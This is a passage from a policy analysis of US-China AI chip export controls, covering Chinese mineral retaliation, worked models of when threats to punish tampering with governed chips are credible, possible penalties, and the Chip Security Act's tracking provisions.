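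Domestic politics gave both leaders reasons for caution. Xi faces a Communist Party congress in 2027 and is still purging senior officials. Trump's party had just lost the midterm elections, and the Nvidia smuggling scandal had strengthened the case for tougher controls. The law firm Morrison Foerster noted predictions of intense scrutiny from the U.S. Congress. Beijing might have seen the rule as a concession to Trump's critics and expected him not to enforce it very strictly.

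That reading gained support when Trump lobbied Nvidia to bring back Jensen Huang, who had resigned as chief executive over his ties to a Chinese businesswoman. Huang is a prominent advocate of selling chips to China. Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official, called Huang's return "a huge victory" for the Chinese, though he thought Beijing had probably planned the mineral extension earlier and only chose when to announce it.

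On the other hand, BIS said in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. Bessent heads the Treasury and leads the trade talks with China, so Beijing could not easily dismiss his department's work as the project of a rogue agency. But he was also well placed to offer private assurances about how Washington would use the licences, though no public evidence shows that he did.

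Tariffs may also have given China a reason not to restore its mineral ban. The Supreme Court had struck down most of Trump's tariffs in February 2026, and Washington was using Section 301 investigations to replace them. China could have lost a better tariff deal by restoring the ban just before Washington announced the results. The Straits Times, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that the new tariffs would not raise total rates above those in existing trade deals. If China held back partly to secure that limit, that part of its restraint had little to do with fear of American chip controls.

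The mineral extension was also a weaker test than it looked, because the gallium ban had never done the United States much harm and bringing it back would have been mostly a signal. China has more leverage through its licensing system for magnets and heavy rare earths, which it never suspended. It has not announced a cut-off, but officials could have begun delaying approvals in late November, and the evidence might appear only in later trade figures or manufacturers' complaints.

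Beijing has most likely stayed silent to protect the truce while it waits to see how Washington will enforce the rule on rented chips. The silence is not yet unusually long. The rule was 19 days old on 5 December, and China may have taken up to three weeks to answer the Pentagon list in June 2026.

### What seven rounds can show

Washington withdrew measures under pressure more than once in 2025, which disproves the strongest claim of American dominance, that China would have to give in because it had more to lose. The claim of complete Chinese dominance is also hard to defend. China's leverage over magnets did not get the main chip controls removed, and Washington added another in November 2026 despite knowing about that leverage. These results don't show what would happen if either side took a step that nobody has tried, such as cutting off large Chinese banks.

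China's pressure worked in 2025 and not before, possibly because magnets matter more than gallium, but the change of president may also explain it. China used only the weaker minerals against Biden, and its later successes all came under Trump. Biden's officials wanted to keep China behind and had little interest in trading chip controls away, whereas Trump often treated them as something to bargain with. Because there was no magnet shortage under Biden, we can't tell how much each factor mattered.

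Each round also affected the next, so they can't be treated as independent tests. The Busan truce gave both sides something to lose in 2026, and by then each knew what the other could do. Companies had also begun to build stockpiles and look for other suppliers. A Chinese threat that worked in 2025 might later fail because the United States was better prepared, or succeed without Beijing having to carry it out.

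A list of measures can also miss successful threats, because a rule that Washington drops for fear of China's reaction never appears on it. The late restrictions on Megaspeed may be an example. ABC News reported that Trump linked them to fear of Beijing's reaction. If he was right, counting only published rules understates China's leverage. It could also miss Chinese measures that Beijing dropped for fear of Washington's reaction.

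China's silence in November is only weak evidence that Beijing is afraid to retaliate. Suppose an observer initially thinks it equally likely that Beijing is afraid and that it is waiting for a better moment. Suppose also that the chance of three weeks of silence is 95 percent if Beijing is afraid and 80 percent if it is waiting. After those three weeks, the probability that Beijing is afraid rises from 50 percent to 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.80), or about 54 percent. These numbers are invented, but the result will be similar for any two explanations that predict nearly the same behaviour.

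Events in January should provide better evidence. If the governments settle their tariff dispute by 10 January and China still lets the gallium ban return on the 28th, the chip rule would be the most likely reason. If BIS refuses most licences and China still extends every suspension and keeps exporting magnets, the case for an American advantage in chips would be stronger. If all the suspensions lapse together, it will be hard to tell whether chips, tariffs or missed deadlines were the cause.

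## When a threat to punish chip tampering would be believed

A target state tempted to tamper with its governed chips has to guess whether inspectors would notice and whether the enforcing state would respond. The target can influence that response through its counter-leverage, because the enforcing state will consider the risk of retaliation before punishing tampering.

### Two conditions

The threat deters the target if the loss it expects from tampering exceeds what it expects to gain:

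(chance of detection) × (chance of punishment) × (penalty) > gain from tampering

Once inspectors have found tampering, the enforcing state has a reason to punish it only if:

value of upholding the rule > lost sales + (chance of retaliation) × (cost of retaliation)

An example with invented numbers shows how the two conditions interact. Suppose the chance of detecting tampering is 0.9, and the target would gain 3 by tampering but lose 10 if punished. If detected tampering were always punished, the target would expect to lose 9. An expected loss of 3 is enough to deter it, so the chance that detection leads to punishment must be at least one-third.

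Suppose the rule is worth 4 to the enforcing state, which would lose 1 from reduced sales if it punished tampering and another 8 if the target retaliated. Punishing would then gain it 3 before any retaliation, so if the chance of retaliation is above 3/8, or 37.5 percent, the state does better not to punish. A target that knows these numbers and is sure to retaliate therefore expects no punishment, and it tampers.

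Perfect detection would lower the required chance of punishment from 33 to 30 percent, but the actual chance would still be zero, so the outcome would be the same. If the harm from retaliation were cut to 2.5, perhaps with stockpiles, the enforcing state would lose at most 3.5 by punishing. That is less than the 4 the rule is worth, so it would punish even if retaliation were certain.

Even certain punishment would not deter the target if tampering were worth more than 9 to it, for instance because it could then finish an important military project.

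### What the target has to guess

A real target does not know how much the enforcing state values the rule. Suppose the target considers every value from 0 to 8 equally likely, so the average is still 4. If retaliation is 50 percent likely, the enforcing state expects to lose 1 + 4 = 5 by punishing. The chance that it values the rule at more than 5 is three in eight, or 37.5 percent. That is just enough to deter the target, even though a state known to value the rule at exactly 4 would not punish. Some uncertainty about its resolve can therefore help the enforcing state.

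The table shows how likely retaliation can be before the threat stops working, if one number changes at a time.

| Case | Chance of punishment needed to deter | Highest chance of retaliation at which the threat still deters |
|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 33 percent | 54 percent |
| Perfect detection | 30 percent | 58 percent |
| Retaliation costs 7 instead of 8 | 33 percent | 62 percent |
| Retaliation costs 4 instead of 8 | 33 percent | 100 percent |
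| Tampering gains the target 5 instead of 3 | 56 percent | 32 percent |

Reducing the cost of retaliation by an eighth helps more here than making detection perfect, but only because detection was already good. In Tavenner's interview, Feldgoise compares chip smuggling to an iceberg and says it makes a big difference whether 50 or 90 percent of it is hidden. If inspectors had a 50 percent chance of detecting tampering, punishment after detection would have to be 60 percent likely to deter the target. If they had a 10 percent chance, the target would expect to lose at most 1, so no threat of this size would deter it. Feldgoise expects location checks to deter some smuggling by making it more expensive, but calls the amount unknowable.

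Retaliation also varies in severity, from the magnet shortage of 2025 to China's mild replies in the summer of 2026. Suppose the enforcing state expects a 20 percent chance of a magnet cut-off that would cause a loss of 8, a 60 percent chance of a minor reply that would cause a loss of 1, and otherwise only a verbal response. Its expected loss is 1.6 + 0.6 = 2.2, so punishment is worthwhile even though some retaliation is very likely. The target can try to deter punishment by making a severe reply look more probable than it is.

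### Why tampering is harder to punish than an open breach

Tampering leaves room for argument about what happened and who was responsible, whereas everyone would know both if a government expelled the inspectors or announced that it would no longer obey the rules.

A seal can break because of a fault, a careless repair or rough handling. Suppose a country has a million governed chips and one seal in a thousand breaks by accident each year. Inspectors who checked every chip would find about 1,000 broken seals even if nobody had tampered with any. If the government secretly tampered with 500 chips, the inspectors would find about 1,500, and each would be twice as likely to be an accident as a violation. A careful government would spread the tampering across many data centres, because 500 broken seals in one place would be much stronger evidence.

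Mistakes by the accuser make denial easier. In August 2026 the US Justice Department named the Senate, the Federal Reserve, NASA and other institutions as victims of QTFY, which it called a Chinese state-sponsored hacking group. Two days later it changed "victims" to "targets" because the FBI's affidavit said the hackers had broken into only some of them, according to The News International's *US revises Chinese hack claims after China hits back over ‘state-sponsored’ charges* (2026). China's Foreign Ministry said the American statement "lacks factual evidence". The correction did not clear the group, but Beijing could cite it when denying the accusation.

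The enforcing state may also have better evidence than it can publish. Feldgoise says American export-control officers rely partly on intelligence and tips from industry. If the enforcing state reveals that an informant or an intercepted message exposed the tampering, it could lose that source and teach the target what to hide next time. But if it keeps the evidence secret, the allies it needs for a chip embargo have to take its word. Broken seals would help because international inspectors can examine them, which is one advantage of tamper-evident chips over intelligence alone.

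Even solid proof of tampering may not show who ordered it. Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, copied more than 2,000 pages of the company's AI secrets and founded a start-up in China, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology. He told investors about China's national AI policies and applied to a talent programme run by the Shanghai government, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). In January 2026 a jury convicted him of stealing trade secrets and of economic espionage, which in American law means stealing them to benefit a foreign government. A judge later dismissed the espionage charges and sentenced him to 12 months in prison, and the Justice Department is appealing, according to the Associated Press's *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms* (2026). The theft was amply proven, but the link to the Chinese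 state was still in dispute more than two years after Ding's arrest.

A cloud company caught with altered chips would raise the same doubt. Its government could blame the company, fine it and promise to cooperate. The enforcing state would then have to choose between punishing one firm, which its government could replace, and punishing a whole country on uncertain evidence.

### Violations too small for a crisis

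A government could also make detection less likely by tampering with only a few chips at a time. Suppose inspectors check a random 1 percent of a country's chips and always recognise a broken seal. They have a 99 percent chance of finding at least one altered chip if the government has tampered with 500, but only about a 40 percent chance if it has tampered with 50. These figures assume the government cannot keep the altered chips away from inspectors.

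Small violations are also less worth punishing. If the enforcing state loses 0.5 by letting one pass, it will not give up sales worth 1 to punish it, even without any risk of retaliation. After eight violations it has lost 4, the value of the whole rule in the original example, though none was worth punishing on its own. The state could announce in advance that it would count violations together, but the target might doubt that the eighth would bring a crisis when the first seven had not. Whether the state could also match small violations with small penalties depends on the choice of penalty.

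Sellers also have an interest in overlooking violations, because they lose sales when violations are stopped. In the Megaspeed smuggling case, The New York Times reported that Nvidia's general counsel contacted Commerce Department investigators in August 2025 and that the case later moved to the Justice Department, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026). The stronger claim that the contact came before a halt appears in the headline of Stanciuc (2026), *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in*.

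The government disputes this. A joint statement by the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) says that investigators asked Nvidia for records in May 2025 and visited Megaspeed with Singaporean officials in June, and that the Justice Department then took the lead. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. The investigation began in 2024, but nobody had announced charges by 1 December 2026. If it takes two years to decide what one company did with its chips, a government that needs its tampered chips for only a year might not worry much about punishment.

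### Postponed penalties for Chinese hacking

The closest comparison to a state caught tampering with chips is one caught hacking. In the Salt Typhoon campaign, hackers linked to China targeted telecoms companies in the United States and elsewhere, as well as the network of one American state's Army National Guard. They reportedly broke into the phones of Trump and Vice President JD Vance.

On 3 December 2025 the Financial Times reported that Washington had halted plans to sanction China's Ministry of State Security over the campaign, to avoid derailing the truce. Reuters relayed the story but could not immediately verify it. Malay Mail's *Washington pauses punishing Chinese hackers on rare earths deal* (2025) and Axios' *How China is shackling Trump's cyber agenda* (2025) relied on the same report, so neither independently confirms it.

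Still, the report is probably right. When Axios asked about the pause, a Treasury spokesperson declined to comment, and an American official defended the trade relationship without denying the pause. The Financial Times had also reported that the administration would not enact major new export controls on China, which was broadly true until the rule on rented chips almost a year later.

Reuters later found a similar delay. In 2025 a committee of several US agencies approved adding the AI developer DeepSeek, the memory maker CXMT and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the Entity List. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) recounts that the administration had still not listed them by June 2026 because it wanted to avoid friction with Beijing. In China, Global Times' *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026) quoted the view that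 the delay, if true, was "a positive signal".

Salt Typhoon resembles the case in which perfect detection does not help. The US government knew about the hacking and blamed China for it, but apparently decided that a penalty would do more harm than good, even though the penalty was not severe. Sanctions on an intelligence agency are mostly what Fishman calls "stigmatization", meaning sanctions that express disapproval without much hope of changing behaviour. He warns that relying on symbolic sanctions in a crisis can signal a lack of resolve, and withholding them presumably signals even less resolve.

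The case is limited evidence. The United States and China spy on each other and have no agreement forbidding it, so Washington had no shared rule to uphold, whereas a buyer of governed chips would have accepted the safeguards and inspections in advance. The sanctions would also have done little, so Washington gave up little by postponing them. Matt Pearl of CSIS told Axios that earlier administrations had also softened their criticism of China during economic negotiations, and that indictments, visa restrictions and cyberattacks on the hackers remained possible.

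### Whom Washington did punish during the truce

Some penalties continued during the truce. The Justice Department publicly accused QTFY in August 2026. By November the Trump administration had charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations. In October the State Department imposed sanctions on Ding's start-up, on the incubator MiraclePlus, which had given it seed money, and on three entities linked to MiraclePlus. Beijing promised "necessary measures" in response but did not specify them.

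The penalties in the Ding case were fairly mild, since they mainly stop Americans from investing in the five entities. But Washington had less choice about imposing them, because the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which became law in January 2023, requires the government to sanction foreigners who take part in or benefit from significant thefts of trade secrets. A similar law for chip tampering would make punishment more likely, because a president would have to justify leniency.

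It would not make punishment certain. The sanctions in the Ding case came two and a half years after his arrest. Congress also passed a ban on the Chinese-owned app TikTok with large majorities from both parties, but Trump declined to enforce it.

During the truce, Washington seems to have been readier to punish individuals and small companies than a Chinese ministry or a company as prominent as DeepSeek. The Pentagon's listing of Alibaba and Baidu in June 2026 is an exception, and there are too few cases to establish a rule. But if Beijing sees the same pattern, it may conclude that tampering through an obscure company is fairly safe. Washington would punish the company if inspectors traced the tampering to it, but might hesitate if they traced it to the state.

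### What the record of threats shows

*Threat and imposition of economic sanctions 1945–2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi, 2014) describes the Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions (TIES) data set, which covers sanctions that governments threatened or imposed. It contains 1,412 cases, according to *How Vulnerable is India's Economy to Foreign Sanctions?* (Veetil, 2026). Governments imposed sanctions in 845 of them. In the other 567, or 40 percent, they threatened sanctions but did not impose them.

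Some of those 567 threats worked and others were bluffs. Drezner (2003), in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion*, explains why the successes are easy to miss. A target that would rather concede than suffer sanctions has reason to concede before they begin. Most successful coercion should therefore end at the threat stage, and the sanctions governments do impose fall mainly on targets that have already decided to resist.

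Suppose, for example, that governments threaten sanctions 100 times. The target concedes at once in 30 cases, and the government backs down in 10. Governments impose sanctions in the other 60 cases, and 15 of those targets eventually concede. Someone who studied only the imposed sanctions would find a success rate of 25 percent, even though 45 percent of the threats succeeded.

The same bias would affect a threat to punish tampering. If the threat worked, there would be no penalties to count, and critics might call it empty. There would also be no penalties if the target tampered and went unpunished, so the number of penalties alone cannot show whether the threat works. Inspection results are better evidence. If inspectors with a good chance of detecting tampering find none for years, the threat may be working, although the target may never have wanted to tamper. If they keep finding broken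 seals and nobody is punished, the threat is not working.

Bapat, Heinrich and colleagues used the TIES data to test many possible causes of sanctions success and found that threats of severe costs were far more effective than threats of milder ones. This supports a large penalty, but the cases end in 2005, and a threat severe enough to frighten China would also give it more reason to retaliate. A larger penalty is therefore harder to make believable, and it deters only if the enforcing state would still dare to impose it.

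### Why rivals concede less

Drezner lists four circumstances in which sanctions are more likely to work: the demands are clear, several countries cooperate, no outside power steps in to support the target, and neither side expects much future conflict with the other.

The first three circumstances mostly hold for a rule against tampering. "Do not break the seals" is a clear demand, the chip-producing countries already cooperate to some extent, and no outside power makes enough advanced chips to replace theirs. The last circumstance is the problem, because the United States and China expect to be rivals for decades. A government that gives way to a rival may be weaker in their next dispute and invite further demands, so it has a reason to resist even when conceding would be less harmful in the short run.

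In the worked example, this would raise the target's gain from tampering, since obeying the rule would now put it at a disadvantage. If the gain rose from 3 to 5, punishment would have to be 56 percent likely instead of 33 percent. Drezner calls the result a paradox, because governments are most eager to use sanctions against the countries they are least likely to coerce successfully. A friendly country would probably restore its seals quickly if inspectors caught it, but the enforcing state would be reluctant to threaten it.

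Controlling a chokepoint does not remove this difficulty. Drezner thinks it makes coercion more common, because a state can act alone and at lower cost, but leaves the conditions for success much the same. American financial sanctions did enormous damage to Iran and Venezuela without producing the concessions Washington wanted.

Timing could reduce the problem for governed chips. The threat is more likely to work before any tampering than after it, because a government can quietly leave the chips' seals intact without admitting that the threat influenced it. If it has to restore the seals after an accusation, it gives way in public.

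### The case for punishing anyway

A single violation may not be worth a crisis, but the enforcing state also has to consider later ones. Suppose each unpunished violation leads to another a year later, and the state loses 2 each time. If it gives each year half the weight of the last, its total loss is 2 + 1 + 0.5 and so on, which approaches 4. That is the value of the rule in the original example, and it is too low to justify punishment if retaliation is likely. A more patient government, which gives each year four-fifths the weight of the last, would count a total loss of 10. To avoid that, it would accept losing 1 in sales and 8 from certain retaliation.

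This calculation favors the enforcing state because it assumes that one punishment would end the tampering. The target also has a reputation to protect. If China did not respond to one penalty, it might expect more, so repeated dealings can also make retaliation more likely. Two governments that both want to look firm may then fight over a violation that neither would have considered worth a fight by itself.

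If China escaped punishment, other buyer countries too weak to retaliate would have good reason to call the rule unfair and might refuse inspections. Enforcing the rule against China therefore also helps maintain it for other buyers.

The United States would start with damaged credibility because it suspended the affiliates rule under Chinese pressure in 2025. Fishman points out that it also lifted sanctions on about 140 million barrels of Iranian oil in March 2026, while at war with Iran, to lower prices after Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz. But presidents may underestimate what voters will accept. Fishman notes that in 2022 most Americans told pollsters they would pay more for fuel to punish Russia, yet President Biden held back from aggressive sanctions on Russian oil.

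The strongest reason to punish tampering would be that the chips might be used to train a dangerous AI system. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that the tampered chips will help cause a disaster in which the enforcing state loses 200. That expected loss of 10 raises the stakes from 4 to 14, well above the 9 that the state would lose by punishing the tampering if retaliation were certain.

But a penalty is worth that much only if it prevents the disaster. A ban on new chips would not switch off the ones already in the data centre. If the ban reduced the chance of disaster only from 5 to 4 percent, it would add 2 to the value of punishing rather than 10, and the total of 6 would still be less than 9. The target could also expect to gain so much from a very powerful system that the threatened penalty would not outweigh it. When the stakes are very high, a penalty that can interrupt the training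 itself is therefore better.

The target would also have to believe that the enforcing state took the danger seriously. In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the H200 to China in return for a quarter of the revenue. A buyer might expect to settle a tampering dispute with a payment too.

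## Which penalties for tampering are least exposed to retaliation

A small penalty can deter as well as a large one if it is more certain. In the last section's example, the target gained 3 by tampering and inspectors had a 0.9 chance of noticing. The target would expect to lose 3.6 if Washington always imposed a penalty of 4 after detection, and the same amount if Washington dared to impose a penalty of 10 only 40 percent of the time. Washington could more reliably impose the smaller penalty if Beijing would respond to it with a protest but to the larger one by causing a magnet shortage. A penalty below about 3.3 would not deter the target even if it always followed detection.

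The likely replies in this table are judgements based on how China answered similar measures between 2023 and 2026.

| Penalty | Harm to the target state | Speed | New political decision? | Harm to the enforcing side | Likely reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prosecute individuals | Very small | Months to years | No | Small | Protest |
| Fine or blacklist one firm | Small to large, depending on the firm | Weeks | Yes, for a prominent firm | Lost sales to that firm | Similar penalties on American firms |
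| Refuse one buyer's next shipment | Moderate | Weeks | No, if the supplier decides | Almost none while chips are scarce | Protest, or pressure on the supplier |
| End support and updates | Small at first, then growing | Months | Probably | Lost service revenue and users | Pressure on the supplier |
| Let operating licences lapse | Very large | Days | No, if renewal depends on inspections | Loss of trust among other buyers | Possibly mineral controls |
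| Cut remote access | Large | Days | Yes, at present | Lost revenue for foreign data centres | Only warnings so far |
| Ban sales to the whole country | Very large in the long run | Years | Yes | Lost sales | Mineral controls |

### Prosecutions and blacklists

American prosecutors can already charge smugglers under export law without a decision from the president. Prosecutors and journalists have exposed more than ten AI chip smuggling schemes, according to Tavenner.

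China does not appear to have retaliated against any American smuggling prosecution with a mineral or trade measure. None of the seven rounds of pressure since 2023 began with a prosecution. Chinese officials could have quietly delayed a magnet licence in response to one, but nobody has reported it. During the truce, American officials kept charging smugglers but postponed blacklisting DeepSeek, which suggests they expected prosecutions to be less likely to provoke retaliation.

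Beijing can treat smugglers as private offenders, and some defendants in smuggling cases worked for an American server maker. An indictment of a state laboratory would be harder to ignore. Prosecutions do too little harm to a government to deter it, but they might make tampering slower and more expensive by scaring off the brokers and engineers needed for it, at least those who live or travel outside China.

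Blacklisting a firm can do far more damage than fining it, as ZTE found in 2018, but it carries a greater risk of retaliation. China responded to the Pentagon's June 2026 list with export controls on American companies. However, a foreign firm will pay a fine only if it still wants American goods.

### Refused shipments and lost support

Nvidia already has much of what it would need to refuse a shipment. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) describes new rules for neoclouds, companies that buy Nvidia's chips and rent out the computing power. Neoclouds must name their customers and state how much capacity each one needs before Nvidia allocates them chips. Nvidia can also reclaim the chips if a data centre falls behind schedule. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* adds that cloud providers must join a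 monitoring programme to qualify as official partners.

Nvidia could use the same system to withhold new chips from a buyer whose existing chips failed an inspection. While demand exceeds supply, this would cost Nvidia almost nothing, because another customer would buy them. In the earlier example, the enforcing state lost 1 in sales by punishing and could accept at most a 37.5 percent chance of retaliation. Without lost sales, that limit rises to 50 percent. Delaying a shipment is also less of a public challenge than issuing a government order, just as delaying a magnet licence is less of one than imposing an embargo.

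This penalty depends on a company that profits from overlooking violations, at least when chips are no longer scarce. It would also have little direct effect on China, because Nvidia has stopped selling H200s there. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia still earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in China last quarter.

If a supplier ended support, chips the buyer already owns would keep running, but without software updates, security fixes or spare parts, so the owner would lose a little more computing power each month. Suppliers dislike this kind of penalty. The MATCH Act, a bill on chipmaking equipment, would at first have banned servicing restricted machines in China. Negotiators softened the bill to require American permission instead. The requirement would apply to companies such as ASML, which expects about 20 percent of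 its revenue this year to come from China. Nvidia would also worry about losing Chinese developers, who would move to Huawei's software sooner without its support.

### Lapsed licences and rented chips

Withholding operating licences could be the most powerful penalty because it affects every governed chip a buyer owns. Suppose a state has 500,000 governed chips and secretly tampers with 50,000. It may have disabled licensing on those, but the other 450,000 would still slow drastically when their licences expired. To protect itself, the state would have to tamper with all 500,000, which inspectors would be very unlikely to miss.

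If licences were renewed only after a clean inspection, the penalty would take effect unless an official stepped in to stop it. The supplier could also adjust the penalty, for instance by letting licences lapse at only one data centre. A sudden nationwide shutdown would be much more dangerous. It could disable hospitals and banks that had nothing to do with the tampering, and Beijing might well respond by restricting magnet exports.

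A licence that let Washington switch off foreign data centres would give other buyers a reason to seek alternatives to American suppliers. Fishman recounts that China launched its own payment system in 2015 after seeing Washington restrict Russian firms' access to American finance. That system now has about 1,700 participating institutions. European governments are already paying for alternatives to American cloud services for similar reasons.

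No American law yet requires a licence to operate AI chips. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip and a check of that licence before the chip could connect.

Cutting remote access is the strongest penalty available now. Under the November 2026 rule, BIS controls large rentals to Chinese companies indirectly, by threatening the data centre operator's future supply of chips. An operator that already had enough chips might ignore the threat. Morrison Foerster also thinks some of BIS's claims about the legality of earlier rentals could be contested.

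Renting makes tampering harder because the chips stay in someone else's data centre, and the customer would need help from its staff to open one. If a customer lost access, the immediate financial cost would fall mostly on companies in places like Malaysia rather than on American carmakers. Those companies and their suppliers are already uneasy. In Martin (2026), *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, a reseller with a hub in Malaysia supports safeguards but worries about "vilifying an entire region" and about the extra checks on honest customers.

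In the first months, a country-wide ban on sales would have less effect than a rental cut-off and provoke Beijing more. It would also punish many companies that had not tampered with anything. This penalty depends most on allied support, because a target that could still buy Korean memory and Taiwanese processors would soon need fewer American chips.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

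The Chip Security Act is mainly meant to stop smuggling, but it would also establish the first steps in enforcement against tampering. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026. Rehman has no legal training, but the quoted passages are fairly clear.

A "chip security mechanism" can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, and it must help verify whether someone has illegally diverted the chip. Periodic audits at the buyer's site and timed location signals would count, as would a company's own attestation, according to Newsroom America. The Commerce Department would choose among them. The Georgetown researchers in Tavenner's interview recommend accepting only timed location checks and physical inspections for now. If Commerce accepted attestations, an exported chip could comply with the law without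 having any safeguard to tamper with.

Rehman also objects that "periodic" audits need not be random. A company that knows when the auditors are coming can move incriminating equipment elsewhere. Advance notice is a bigger problem for detecting tampering than for detecting smuggling, because a few altered chips are easier to hide than a missing shipment.

The act would require Commerce to write a rule for reporting to BIS. A report would be due if a mechanism still could not confirm that a chip was where it should be after a reasonable time for checks and repairs, or if there was evidence of tampering or attempted tampering, including efforts to disable or deceive the mechanism. The quoted passage leaves Commerce to decide who must report, though CSIS describes the duty as falling on exporters. An exporter might therefore have to report a chip that had only stopped responding, which would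 catch more tampering but also produce many false alarms.

The passages Rehman quotes set no penalty for tampering and would not oblige Washington to act against a foreign government. Companies that broke the new rules would presumably face the usual penalties under export law, such as fines, prosecution or the loss of licences. A penalty that Congress fixed in advance would be harder to bargain away, since the American measures that China got reversed in 2025 were all executive actions.

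Commerce would have a year to require the basic mechanisms and write the reporting rule, compared with 180 days in the original 2025 bill. It would have two years to assess stronger mechanisms and up to two more to require them, if it chose to. A law enacted in December 2026 might not bring stronger safeguards until December 2030. By then Huawei may be making far more chips, and no American law would govern them.

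### Is the act in the defence bill?

Congress planned to pass the Chip Security Act as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, a defence bill it has passed every year for more than half a century. According to reports in July 2026, senators would add the Chip Security Act along with the MATCH Act and the AI Overwatch Act, which restricts chip sales to China. The Chinese embassy in Washington complained of "arbitrary disruption and damage" to supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

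Senator Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, first signalled his support on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Faisal reports that Scott's approval was the last needed to include all three bills. The resulting text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), is dated 8 December.

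According to the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti's *В США ужесточат ограничения на экспорт чипов в Китай* (2026), the bill would require Commerce to refuse licences for the most advanced chips to companies in China and other countries of concern. It would also cap shipments of certain chips to China at half the volume supplied to customers in the United States. The report does not mention the Chip Security Act. The agreement among congressional leaders makes the Act's inclusion likely, but is weaker evidence than a published provision. Both chambers still had to pass the bill, and the president had to sign it.

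### Objections to tracking

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the Chip Security Act in March 2026, calling its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster, who cosponsored the act, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could implement the requirements, but never put this in writing. Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked about his account.

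Nvidia's later conduct supports Foster. On 30 November it announced that neoclouds outside the United States would have to use Fleet Intelligence, its tool for verifying the location and identity of chips. Martin says the tool already monitors more than 100,000 data centre chips. That is less than 2 percent of the chips Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2026, but it's still a real test of the tool. The act also requires only techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" when it becomes law, which weakens the objection.

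Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites a Georgetown estimate that tracking is accurate to about 20 miles at best, and adds that Nvidia has given no start date for the new requirement. That is precise enough to show that a chip has moved from Malaysia to Shanghai, but not that someone has opened it and left it in the same building. The industry's doubts are therefore unconvincing for simple location checks but more reasonable for safeguards that have to withstand tampering in a government laboratory.

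### Keep the buyer dependent or deny it chips?

Washington can threaten to cut off a buyer's chips only if that buyer still expects to receive them. Fishman describes a split in the Trump administration over chip sales to China. Commerce Secretary Lutnick's camp wanted looser limits so that China would become "addicted" to American chips, while Secretary of State Marco Rubio's camp wanted tighter ones to slow China's progress in AI. Fishman thinks each position makes sense for its own goal.

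The defence bill favours denying chips to China. The AI Overwatch Act, as Faisal describes it, would stop sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. During that time, Washington could not credibly threaten to cut off those sales, but it could offer to resume them in return for inspections. Beijing would have less reason to retaliate over failing to earn resumed sales than over losing a supply it already had. The cap on other chips would preserve some of China's dependence, but if it applies to each type of chip separately, the cap will shrink as American customers move to newer models.

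Selling China governed chips would give Washington more to withhold, but it would also give China more chips to tamper with. Suppose a supplier sells a country 100,000 governed chips a year, and the country would need three years to replace that supply. If the supplier cut it off for tampering, the country would lose 300,000 future chips. Suppose also that the country values freeing a chip from its safeguards as much as receiving another governed one. After one year, it could free 100,000 chips, fewer than the 300,000 it would lose. After five years, it could free 500,000 and would still lose only 300,000, so the threat of a cut-off would no longer deter it, even if detection and punishment were certain.

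Chips also lose value as better ones appear. If they lose half their value each year, the country's whole stock will never be worth more than 200,000 new chips (100,000 + 50,000 + 25,000 and so on). The threat would then work until the country could replace its supply in less than two years. Lutnick's argument therefore depends on chips going out of date faster than Huawei can catch up.

Even if the threat worked, the sales could erase most of the American advantage in new computing power, as the Institute for Progress's estimate for the B30A suggests. Safeguards would limit how China used that power only while they worked. If they were tamper-evident, Washington would learn that they had failed, but it would not get the computing power back. China might also refuse the chips because it suspects hidden controls, as it did with the H20.

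Denial gives up oversight as well as leverage. A country that cannot buy governed chips will use smuggled or domestic ones, which inspectors will have no agreed right to examine. A complete embargo also leaves China with less to gain by joining an agreement that covers all large AI projects.

Renting out computing power avoids part of this dilemma. The customer depends on continued access but accumulates no chips, so it loses everything it was renting if access is cut off. It can still download any model it has finished training, and no later penalty will undo that. Until operating licences can withstand tampering by a state, renting under strict limits looks like a better way to keep China dependent than selling it large numbers of chips.

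### How magnet reserves help enforcement

Stockpiles and new suppliers of magnets make punishment more believable by reducing the damage retaliation would do. In the earlier example, the rule was worth 4 to the enforcing state, which would lose 1 in sales by punishing a violation and 8 from retaliation. Suppose the 8 comes from a magnet cut-off that does 1 in damage a month for eight months, until manufacturers have adapted, and that the damage is proportional to the shortage.

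A stockpile equal to three months' use would reduce the total to 5. A second source that supplied half of what manufacturers need would reduce it to 4. With both, manufacturers would draw on the stockpile for only half their needs, so it would last six months instead of three. That would leave two months at half the damage, for a total of 1.

| Preparation | Cost of a magnet cut-off | Highest chance of retaliation at which punishing pays |
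|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 37.5 percent |
| Three-month stockpile | 5 | 60 percent |
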